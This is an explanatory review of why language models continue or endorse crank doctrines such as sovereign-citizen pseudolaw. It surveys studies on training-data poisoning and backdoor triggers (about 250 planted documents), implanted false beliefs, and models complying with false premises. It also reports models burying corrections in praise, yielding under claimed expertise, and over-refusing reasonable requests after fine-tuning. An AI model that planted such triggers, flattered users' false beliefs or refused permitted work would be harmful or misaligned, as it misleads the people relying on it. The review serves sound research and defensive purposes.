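Training favours continuing a pseudolegal affidavit in its own vocabulary because the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In a hypothetical example, "man" follows "the living" 60 per cent of the time in these affidavits and 2 per cent of the time elsewhere. When "man" comes next in an affidavit, the penalty is 0.7 bits for a model that gave it 60 per cent and 5.6 bits for one that gave it 2 per cent. Colons in the name at the top of the page may be enough to distinguish an affidavit from a property listing,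 so training strengthens the link between those colons and "man", even if nobody has labelled the page as pseudolaw.

We can write the probability of an answer as a sum over types of source, where a source means a kind of document and not a particular website:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, source)

On this account, a doctrine's vocabulary affects the answer by changing how probable each source of the text is. Sovereign-citizen terms throughout a prompt make it more probable that the text comes from a document written by an adherent, and such documents mostly go on to endorse the doctrine.

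### An invented example

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 legal texts is a crank text, and that "accepted for value" is 500 times as common in crank texts as in ordinary ones. Before the phrase appears, the odds of a crank source are 1 to 999. The phrase multiplies them by 500, which gives 500 to 999, or a probability of about 33 per cent. If the prompt also contains "living man", and that phrase is 20 times as common in crank texts, the odds become 10,000 to 999, or about 91 per cent.

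The calculation assumes that the phrases occur independently within each type of text, but stock phrases tend to appear together. If "living man" were only twice as common in crank texts as in other texts once "accepted for value" had appeared, the result would be 50 per cent.

It also leaves out the judgments and news reports that quote these phrases to reject them. Suppose there is one such critical text for every two crank texts, and it contains both phrases as often as a crank text does. The weight in the table is the number of texts multiplied by 500 and by 20, except for ordinary texts, where both factors are 1.

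| Type of text | Texts per 1,000 | Weight after both phrases | Probability of this source | Chance that it goes on to endorse the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crank | 1 | 10,000 | 62.5% | 90% |
| Critical | 0.5 | 5,000 | 31.3% | 2% |
| Ordinary | 998.5 | 998.5 | 6.2% | 1% |

The critical texts lower the probability of a crank source from 91 to 62.5 per cent. Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives a 57 per cent chance that the continuation endorses the doctrine. Without the critical texts, it would be 82 per cent.

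Adding more phrases that adherents and judges both use would eventually rule out ordinary texts, but could never raise the probability of a crank source above 67 per cent, the support ratio in this invented corpus. To raise it further, the prompt would need features that separate adherents from judges. A request for a form to send to the bank is more typical of an adherent's page, while "the applicant submits that" is more typical of a judgment.

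Real models may not follow this arithmetic closely. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews the evidence that language models update probabilities this way. Researchers have shown that an ideal predictor does so when its training text comes from a mixture of simple, distinguishable sources, and that trained models can come close to the correct probabilities in controlled tasks. Neither result proves that a model updates this way when it answers an ordinary question in English.

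### Why consistency helps a false doctrine

Training might still favour true claims because, unlike errors, they fit together. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained from scratch. Each mathematics problem in the main corpus appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one made by an error generator. A model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent.

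When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters slightly preferred the truth, choosing the correct solution in 59 per cent of pairs. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one false rule, it did so in 49 per cent. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, also stayed close to 50 per cent in this case. The preference then depended on how common the false rule was. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, and when 80 per cent did, it preferred the false solution in 90 per cent.

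Pseudolaw resembles the consistent rule more than random mistakes, since adherents apply the same few principles to parking fines, mortgages and income tax. But it is inconsistent about contracts, and its factions disagree about when the state was usurped. Krestnikov also found one exception, a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each solution. The correct solution kept a small advantage there (about 56 per cent at 86 million parameters), and Krestnikov could not explain why. The study used small models trained on formal mathematics, so it shows only that prediction alone does not necessarily remove a consistent falsehood.

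### Early tests on conspiracy theories and misconceptions

*Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (Levy, Saxon and Wang, 2021) tested whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI model without assistant training, would produce conspiracy theories from neutral openings such as "The Earth is". The researchers generated 20 continuations for each of 17 topics, or 340 per setting. Seven paid workers compared each continuation with a description of known theories, and the researchers checked those that most workers had marked.

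Nearly 10 per cent of the continuations from the largest version tested (762 million parameters) affirmed a conspiracy theory, compared with about half that for the medium version and just over 1 per cent for the small one. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model favour more probable words, generally made conspiracy theories more common. So for topics such as the Moon landing and the Illuminati, the theory was among the likelier continuations.

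The experiment shows that GPT-2 had learned the theories. It does not test whether clues to a text's source matter, because a neutral opening gives few of them. The trend with size may not continue either, since later work on common misconceptions found that truthfulness fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest ones.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, came much closer to testing the source account. They proposed that truthful writers share features such as a formal style, that untruthful writers share others, and that a model infers from the prompt which group's writing to continue. They gave Alpaca, a small assistant model, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Before the model answered, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity predicted whether the answer would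 be truthful.

The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65 per cent. It did no better than chance on the instruction, which was the same every time, and did best once the model had processed the whole question. Something in the question therefore helped determine whether the answer would be true, perhaps its style or a false assumption in it. The experiment cannot separate the two.

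The researchers also fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples. It answered unrelated test questions more truthfully after training on true answers and less truthfully after training on false ones.

| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 31% |

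Ordinary trivia questions did not produce this gain, so practice at answering questions cannot explain it. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to say no. The rise from 54 to 59 per cent on the other set is within the margin of error. The harm from false answers is clearer, because it appeared on both sets.

In a separate experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny model on arithmetic from several labelled "speakers". Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. When some speakers used the true meaning for nearly every operator and others for almost none, the model extended a speaker's habits to an operator it had never seen that speaker use. When the speakers weren't divided this way, it showed no clear pattern. By analogy, a model trained on sovereign citizens' pages about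 driving and tax might continue their reasoning into a new subject, such as council rates. But the arithmetic data labelled each speaker, whereas a model trained on ordinary text has to infer the speaker from the text itself.

### Narrow training that spreads

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on narrow data can cause "emergent misalignment", in which bad behaviour carries over to subjects outside the training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured this kind of transfer in several families of models. For any given pair of subjects, the more of the behaviour a model learned in one, the more carried over to the other, and this relation was roughly the same across model families and sizes. Changing the usual training settings did not break the relation, so developers could not use those settings to limit the spread without also limiting what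 the model learned.

These results fit the idea that models learn general patterns of behaviour and not just separate answers. But they concern deliberate fine-tuning, whereas crank pages make up a tiny part of pretraining. The results would apply more closely to a company that fine-tuned a model on legal letters, some of them pseudolegal.

An experiment with real misinformation shows how much wording can matter. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, while 183 had faced legal action of various kinds. For *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of one model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The copies trained on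 the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 included the number 183.

Tian and Rizoiu next varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58 per cent of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that described charges never led to it, even when they gave the number 183. The test covered only one story and one model, but it suggests that a doctrine's wording can lead a model to repeat its claims without any false figure or citation. Using "travelling" in place of "driving" might have a similar effect in pseudolaw, though nobody seems to have tested it.

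### How few false documents can matter

Alber and colleagues at New York University published the main experiment on small amounts of false training data in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They chose 20 topics from each of general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5 per cent of the documents in The Pile, a public training corpus, mentioned these topics. The researchers replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of its text on one field's topics with false articles, then trained models on the result. Those models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

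The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of false text that still did harm. TechSpot reports that when false text made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, more than 7 per cent of the answers contained false information. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, cites a test on vaccines in which 2,000 false articles in a corpus of 100 billion tokens increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This increase is a better measure of the false articles' effect than the 7 per cent figure, because an unaltered model also makes mistakes. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the prompts as adversarial, so ordinary patients' questions might have produced fewer harmful answers.

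The vaccine test used a fairly realistic density of false articles, 20 per billion tokens. Jia and colleagues estimate that 46,000 documents in Dolma link vaccines to autism, which works out to the same density. Their estimate for Gerson therapy works out to about 3 per billion. But the false articles in the experiment replaced other text, whereas Dolma has about twice as many documents against the vaccine claim as for it. Document lengths may also differ, so equal density need not mean equal harm.

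Five standard medical benchmarks failed to distinguish the altered models from normal ones. Rewording the prompts and training the models further on instructions did not repair them. Alber and colleagues had more success screening the output. Their screen picks out medical terms and checks the claimed relations between them against a knowledge graph, a database of verified links such as those between drugs and diseases. According to NYU Langone, the university's health system, the screen caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. A similar screen for pseudolaw would need a database of valid legal rules, which differ from country to country.

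*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) used much higher proportions of false material, further training existing models on pairs of true and false statements. When 50 to 100 per cent of the statements were false, more than 55 per cent of the answers changed from correct to false, while the models' general performance remained stable. These percentages are shares of the statements about the chosen facts, whereas Alber's 0.001 per cent is a share of the whole corpus. A claim can be rare in a corpus and still make up most of what the corpus contains on its subject.

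### Why a trigger is not a belief

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents could implant a trigger, a phrase that sets off an unusual response. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens.

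The trigger appeared only in the planted documents, where gibberish always followed it, so no other text competed with it. A claim about birth certificates or vaccines competes with everything else in the corpus on the subject, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model endorse the strawman theory. The result may still matter for terms that a guru has just coined. If a few hundred pages use such a term and no critic has written about it, the model may learn to continue it only as the guru does.

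A trigger is also not a belief as Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define the term in *Believe It or Not*. They count a claim as a belief to the extent that the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much as it does true statements. Gibberish produced after a trigger phrase contains no claim that a model could apply or defend.

To implant false beliefs in a model with 70 billion parameters, Slocum and colleagues trained it on 40,000 varied documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They did not look for the smallest number that would work. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most implanted claims affected the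 model's answers on such tasks and survived a four-turn debate with another model. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much easier to dislodge.

Pseudolegal claims may be more like the cake temperature, since they sound plausible to anyone without legal training, while free-energy claims conflict with basic physics. Slocum and colleagues also found that using varied documents was a key reason implanted claims carried over to related tasks. Many differently worded pages about a doctrine may therefore influence a model more than many copies of one template.

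False claims in a prompt have a weaker effect than false claims in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept false facts given in a prompt. This training worked better than just putting the facts in a prompt, but the models still gave them up when someone argued against them over several turns. A prompt that uses a doctrine's vocabulary probably does more to bring out text patterns the model already has than to create a lasting belief.

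### What post-training changes

In the formula, post-training adds a strong new source, the assistant, and makes it probable in any chat, whatever vocabulary the user uses.

In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic model, classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever kind of speaker it was continuing. They recovered the true answer at least 91 per cent of the time and the false one at least 79 per cent, compared with less than half for unrelated answers. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may only have to change which answer a model picks. Consistent with that, Alpaca improved as much from fine-tuning on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions as on four-fifths. If larger models work in the same way, post-training leaves the doctrine available and changes when the model uses it. Developers may well want this, since a model needs to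 know the strawman theory to explain why it fails.

It is less clear how reliably post-training suppresses false material. Instruction training did not repair Alber's medical models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training, but further training on clean text slowly weakened a related trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether correcting an answer corrects the decisions that depend on it. They trained models on false capital cities, then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. In one version, where false statements replaced the true ones, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons after corrective training, but picked the right card only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. Models never trained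 on the false statements picked the right card 88.4 per cent of the time after the same corrective training.

In another version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as crank pages do on the web. The corrected models still picked the right card 82.7 per cent of the time, so the lasting damage was small at most. Even so, a developer who checks only whether a model denies the strawman theory could miss the theory's influence on a letter the model drafts to a bank.

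## How the wording of a prompt changes the answer

A user can introduce a crank doctrine by assuming one of its claims is true, stating the claim in professional language, or arguing for it the way a conspiracy theorist would. Real prompts often combine all three, but each could affect a model for a different reason. The table shows one pseudolegal claim in several invented wordings.

| Wording | Example |
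|---|---|
| Direct question | Does writing "accepted for value" on a bill pay it? |
| Presupposition | How soon must the bank credit me after I write "accepted for value" on a bill? |
| Professional register | The undersigned having accepted the instrument for value, the debt stands discharged. Summarise the creditor's remaining duties. |
| Conspiratorial style | Every judge rejects "accepted for value", which tells you how much money they are hiding. Help me write a post about it. |

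Researchers have tested all three kinds of wording, but with drug names, exam questions, hospital notes and conspiracy articles, so any conclusion about pseudolaw is an inference from their results.

### Questions that take a claim for granted

In Jia and colleagues' small test, more answers supported a false medical claim when the question assumed it was true. A model might give such an answer because it has learned the false claim, or because it goes along with the premise despite having learned the correct fact. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, separated these explanations by testing models only on facts they had already learned.

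Many drugs have a generic name and a brand name. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen, which many countries call paracetamol. In earlier work, the researchers had found that all five of their models could match such names almost perfectly. They then wrote requests that make sense only if the two names belong to different drugs, similar to asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Rejecting such a request takes no medical judgement, because both names refer to the same drug.

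Each model received requests about 50 drugs, first without help and then with two hints. One hint gave the model permission to refuse, and the other prompted it to recall how the names were related. Another model graded the answers, and people checked its grading.

| Model | Refusals without hints | Refusals with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
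| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 of 50 | at least 33 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Without hints, the three GPT models complied every time. Permission to refuse alone raised refusals to 31 for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4, so these models could often spot the problem but complied by default. The same permission hardly changed the Llama models' answers. With both hints, the smallest Llama model refused most requests but usually gave no correct reason, which would leave a confused patient no better informed.

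Chen and colleagues point out that the hint about drug names can be written only by someone who already knows which fact the user has got wrong. A user who asks which form separates him from his strawman will not add a reminder that the strawman does not exist. A developer could include a general permission to refuse in the instructions that accompany every chat, but the Llama results suggest that this would help some models much more than others.

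The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs not in the training set. GPT-4o mini went from refusing 12 of 100 requests to refusing all 100, and it gave the right reason for 79 of them. Llama 3 8B went from 30 refusals to 99, with the right reason for 70. Refusals also rose for requests about singers, writers and places with two names, although the training examples were all about drugs.

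Fine-tuning also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests. Of the 20 that the researchers sent, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance, since the models explained their refusals and their scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed. But refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests would annoy most users, and 20 requests are too few to measure the problem well. The flawed requests in the test also all made the same kind of mistake, treating two names for one thing as two things. A model can reject those by comparing the names, whereas rejecting a question about strawman forms takes some knowledge of law.

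These models are also old, and some newer products do much better on related tests. Modi (2026) tested six consumer chatbots with requests for health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. But a request for disinformation may be easier to recognise than an honest question based on a mistake.

### Premises that give the model something to work with

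Models may accept some unsupported premises more readily than others. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added made-up premises to school mathematics problems and varied whether the premise was useful for the calculation. One problem, about a man called Jones, asked for a total in dollars but gave no prices. One version of the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", and another began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". The problem supported neither premise, but the first supplied a number to multiply by.

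With the premise about Ohio, the model answered that the total could not be determined because the problem contained no financial information. With the premise about the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42, without mentioning that the problem gave no price.

Madiraju repeated this comparison with 150 problems per condition and four models with about 2 billion to 26 billion parameters. The models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to identify the question as unanswerable when the premise was usable. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. In a second test, the models flagged a missing fact up to 42 percentage points less often when the prompt presented it as a statement rather than a question.

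Madiraju notes that doing the calculation can be reasonable, because people often ask "what if" questions and nothing in the prompt told the models to reject new premises. Those premises were also only unsupported, so the result may not apply to a doctrine's false claims. Still, crank doctrines supply many premises that a model could use in a calculation, because gurus sell procedures with forms, deadlines and amounts. Suppose someone asks, "Given that my birth certificate account holds $2 million, how much is left after I discharge a $30,000 car loan?" The model can answer by subtracting. If Madiraju's result carries over, it would be less likely to challenge the account here than if asked directly whether such accounts exist.

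Telling a model to check the premise first does not always help. Madiraju instructed the smallest model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 per cent, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 per cent. The result comes from one instruction on one small model, so it mainly shows that developers need to test such instructions before relying on them.

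### Corrections that readers miss

Most studies of false premises label each answer only by whether it contains pushback. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined where the pushback occurs in an answer, how the model phrases it, and whether readers change their minds.

The researchers turned the wrong options in 179 multiple-choice exam questions into false statements and put them into prompts in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement or a professor asked for academic papers about it. Neither asked whether it was true, so a model had to raise the problem itself. The seven models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen 3.5.

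Another model then labelled phrases in the answers as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation. On 1,000 lines that native speakers also labelled, the model's labels agreed with theirs fairly well, though less closely than two native speakers agreed with each other.

Of the answers to students and professors, 65.3 per cent contained some pushback. In 29.4 per cent of all these answers, or 45 per cent of those with pushback, the model mixed the pushback with praise or confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most often, in 60.1 per cent of its answers. Mixed answers tended to begin with the agreeable part, and the corrections were easy to miss. The average answer ran to almost 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

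Models also pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than to a friend. When they did push back, they tended to refute students more explicitly than professors. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most answers that pushed back did so only indirectly.

To find out how such answers affected readers' beliefs, the researchers recruited 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements on a five-point scale, read a model's answer about each one, and then rated the statements again. One group read answers with explicit refutation, and others read indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. The researchers presented the task as a test of study suggestions and asked for three search terms from each answer, so that participants had a reason to read the answers without looking for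 errors.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the accuracy ratings of the false statements. The table shows how often they rated these statements somewhat or very inaccurate after reading.

| Type of answer | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |

Even after explicit refutation, people rated the statement as inaccurate less than half the time. Chinese speakers followed a different pattern. Their ratings changed significantly only after affirmation followed by indirect pushback. This could reflect different expectations about politeness, or it could be chance, since dividing 300 people evenly by language and type of answer would leave only 25 in each group.

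The statements were dry exam facts that the participants had little reason to defend, whereas someone trying to save a house from foreclosure has a strong reason to read an answer hopefully. If a chatbot writes that "courts have viewed this approach with scepticism", a researcher would count the sentence as indirect pushback, but a sovereign citizen already expects scepticism from courts and could read it as confirmation. Counts of pushback therefore probably overestimate how well a model corrects believers.

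The researchers also tested a simple remedy, which was to start the model's answer with the words "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. In samples of 500 prompts per model and language, this increased pushback, and in English it brought some models up to the rate they achieved when asked directly whether a statement was true. It also reduced affirmation and indirect phrasing but did not always eliminate them. Some of the extra pushback was against true statements.

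Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky proposed this remedy in an earlier paper. It fits a pattern in the reasoning that many of the models write before their final answer. Over 95 per cent of the Qwen 3.5 models' reasoning texts contained the word "wait", compared with 2.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Qwen models still pushed back almost as often with students and professors as with direct questions. The remedy is mainly useful to developers, because ordinary chat apps do not let users write the start of an answer.

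### False claims in professional language

The largest test of professional language is by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They sent 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information to 20 models, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reprints the journal's editorial on the study. A press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, titled *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models.

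The researchers presented the false claims in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with a single false recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical cases written by doctors. They also varied the wording of each case, from neutral to emotional or leading. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

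Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically* reports that the models failed to challenge about 46 per cent of false claims written in clinical language and about 9 per cent of those in casual language. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that a claim's wording affects these models' responses more than its correctness does.

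The two percentages alone do not support such a strong conclusion. Particle.news describes them as results for the same misinformation in different styles, but Mount Sinai's account of the design suggests that the claims differed too. The Reddit items were common myths that many web pages refute. The researchers made up the recommendations in the discharge notes, so the models had probably never seen them refuted in that form, and the rest of each note was genuine. Either difference could make a model do better on the Reddit items, even if informal language had no effect.

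Other evidence does suggest that style has some effect of its own. The editorial reports that models were particularly vulnerable to misinformation in an authoritative tone, and *Pushback in a Haystack* found that models pushed back less when the same statements were attributed to a textbook. Authority can also matter over several turns. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a test by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned many correct answers about climate under pressure that included claims of expertise.

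The account of sources in the previous section may explain this. Real discharge notes seldom contain false advice, and the text after a recommendation is usually written as if the advice were sound. A model that has learned this pattern would tend to continue a false note as if its advice were sound too. Medical training could strengthen this tendency, which would fit the editorial's report that models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones.

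GPT-4o had the best results of the 20 models in Omar's study, but it complied with all 50 of Chen's requests about drug names. These findings can both be right because the two studies asked for different things. A model that is good at judging a recommendation in a document may still write whatever comparison a user requests, so developers cannot assume that a good result with one kind of wording will carry over to another.

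Pseudolaw is a difficult case for this explanation because its style contains mixed signals. A model might treat an affidavit as reliable because its grammar partly resembles a lawyer's. But the stock phrases and odd punctuation might lead a model with suitable post-training to explain why the doctrine fails. A model without that training might continue the affidavit as an adherent would.

Researchers could test which effect is stronger by writing the same false claim in plain English, in competent legal English and in a guru's template, while keeping the user's request identical. The competent legal English may be the most dangerous version, since it would sound as authoritative as a lawyer's writing without the telltale signs of pseudolaw.

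### Conspiratorial reasoning

A text can also be conspiratorial in the way it argues, whatever its subject or vocabulary. Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *CONSPIRED*, collected 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles and labelled them with six traits from a handbook by cognitive scientists:

- contradictory beliefs
- extreme suspicion of official accounts
- an assumption that the people in charge have evil motives
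- a view of oneself as both victim and hero
- immunity to evidence
- a belief that nothing happens by accident

Immunity to evidence means treating evidence against the theory as part of the conspiracy, as sovereign citizens do with defeats in court.

For their main test of models, Bates and colleagues chose 50 false claims from a fact-checking dataset and matched each with a conspiratorial excerpt on a similar topic, such as vaccines. They asked six models to rewrite each text to sound more journalistic, then recorded whether the model refused, raised doubts while engaging with the text, or rewrote it without objection. The table shows how often four of the models rewrote the texts without objection, and the average across models.

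| Model | Conspiratorial excerpts | Fact-checked false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini | 42% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 22% |
| Average of all six models | 40.3% | 19.7% |

The models complied about twice as often with the conspiratorial excerpts as with the fact-checked claims. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest difference in outright refusals, refusing 48 per cent of the claims but only 2 per cent of the excerpts.

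The cause may be the length of the excerpts rather than conspiratorial reasoning. The excerpts were 80 to 120 words long, while each fact-checked claim was a single sentence, so there was more to rewrite and the false part may have been harder to notice. Bates and colleagues reply that Claude refused the two kinds of text at similar rates (44 and 48 per cent), which length alone would not explain. But Claude's rate of full compliance rose from 8 to 28 per cent.

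Familiarity is another possible cause, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. Training data probably contains popular fact-checked claims alongside their refutations, but few people refute an obscure conspiracy article. This resembles Jia and colleagues' result for magnet therapy, which has few critics on the web. If familiarity explains the result, a model would also be more likely to polish an obscure pseudolegal argument than a famous one.

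The rewriting task also limits the conclusion. An editor can make someone else's text sound journalistic without believing it, and the three categories do not measure how many of the original traits survive in the new version. Bates and colleagues argue that even answers that express some doubt can do harm, because they often present the conspiracy theory as one side of a legitimate debate. This is plausible, but they did not test how readers react.

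When tested on the whole dataset, GPT-4o refused only 10.3 per cent of the excerpts. Refusals were associated with just two traits, evil motives and immunity to evidence. Much pseudolegal writing is dry and procedural, and a notice about a bill may not mention a villain. If other models behave like GPT-4o, the style of such a notice is unlikely to make them refuse.

Models that recognised conspiratorial reasoning did not always refuse to rewrite it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally good at identifying an excerpt's main trait, but in the test with 50 excerpts GPT-4o refused 6 per cent and Claude 44 per cent. Training a model to recognise pseudolaw may therefore change its answers very little unless developers also teach it how to respond when it does.

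### Surveys of conspiracy beliefs

Researchers have also given models the surveys that psychologists use to measure conspiracy beliefs in people. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, combined four such surveys into 126 items. They tested four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, including a version of Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed. The models rated their agreement with each item from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

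When the prompt included no added beliefs, the models agreed moderately that the public never learns the truth about many things (3.8 on average) and that there are no coincidences (3.4), but disagreed with items about UFOs (2.2). A high score on the first theme is hard to interpret, because a sensible person could agree that politicians often hide their motives. People in an earlier survey averaged about 4.1 on that item, and the models averaged 3.9. The models differed more from people on whether secret activities often connect seemingly unrelated events, averaging 3.8 compared with 2.9 for people, although the margin of error for the models was about half a point.

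The researchers then added a list of beliefs from one theme to the prompt and tested the models on every theme. Average agreement rose above 4.5 for all five conspiracy themes, while answers to unrelated control questions hardly changed. In most combinations, the listed beliefs and the test questions came from different themes, so agreement seems to have carried over between themes. That would fit Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, in which a small model extended a speaker's habits to new cases.

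However, the prompt presented the list as someone's beliefs, and it is correct to predict that a person with several conspiracy beliefs will hold others. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that adopting a supplied profile is normal instruction-following. They are more concerned that the models did so without the refusals that prompts about topics such as racism often produce.

The result is relevant to crank doctrines because users often describe their beliefs before asking a question. A prompt that begins with several paragraphs about corrupt courts and hidden accounts gives a model plenty of information about what the user wants to hear. But the survey asked only for numbers and short justifications, so it cannot show whether a model would give that user false legal advice.

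### What nonsense questions can test

The benchmark BullshitBench tests whether models challenge questions that make no sense. Its creator, Peter Gostev, wrote questions that use real technical terms in plausible sentences but have no meaningful answer. The current version has 100 questions: 40 about software and 15 each about law, medicine, finance and physics, according to the project's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*. One legal question asks about the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a board resolution, a quantity that does not exist.

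Three models from different companies judge each answer. They record clear pushback if the answer rejects the question, partial pushback if it raises some problems but still engages with the premise, and acceptance if it treats the question as valid. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. The table's rates of clear pushback for successive models come mostly from Arena, a site that compares AI models. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from the project's May 2026 update.

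| Company | Clear pushback, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 12%, GPT-5.4 48%, GPT-5.5 chat 34% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 15%, Gemini 3 Pro 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 91% |

Companies have since released newer models, so these scores record progress up to early 2026 and are not a current ranking. With 100 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so some of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance. The 15 legal questions are too few to compare models usefully, because each one changes the score by almost 7 points.

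Larger models generally did better, with some big exceptions. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 78 per cent, while the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13 per cent. This suggests that post-training matters a great deal, which is encouraging because developers can change it.

More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on the benchmark's published answers, compares 25 pairs of results in which the same model used different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning lowered the score in 11 pairs, raised it in 8, and made no clear difference in 6. Arena suggests that companies train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use the extra reasoning to construct an answer.

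Orbis argues that the scoring exaggerates this effect. The judges are told to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which disadvantages long answers. Reasoning made Claude's answers slightly shorter and other models' answers longer, and longer answers tended to lose points. But the correlation was fairly weak (−0.38), so length can explain only part of the drop.

Answering a legal question without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began by stating that the effect it was asked about was zero. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and built an answer from theories of persuasion. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second answer, but the low score seems right, because a lawyer who relied on that answer would have been badly misled.

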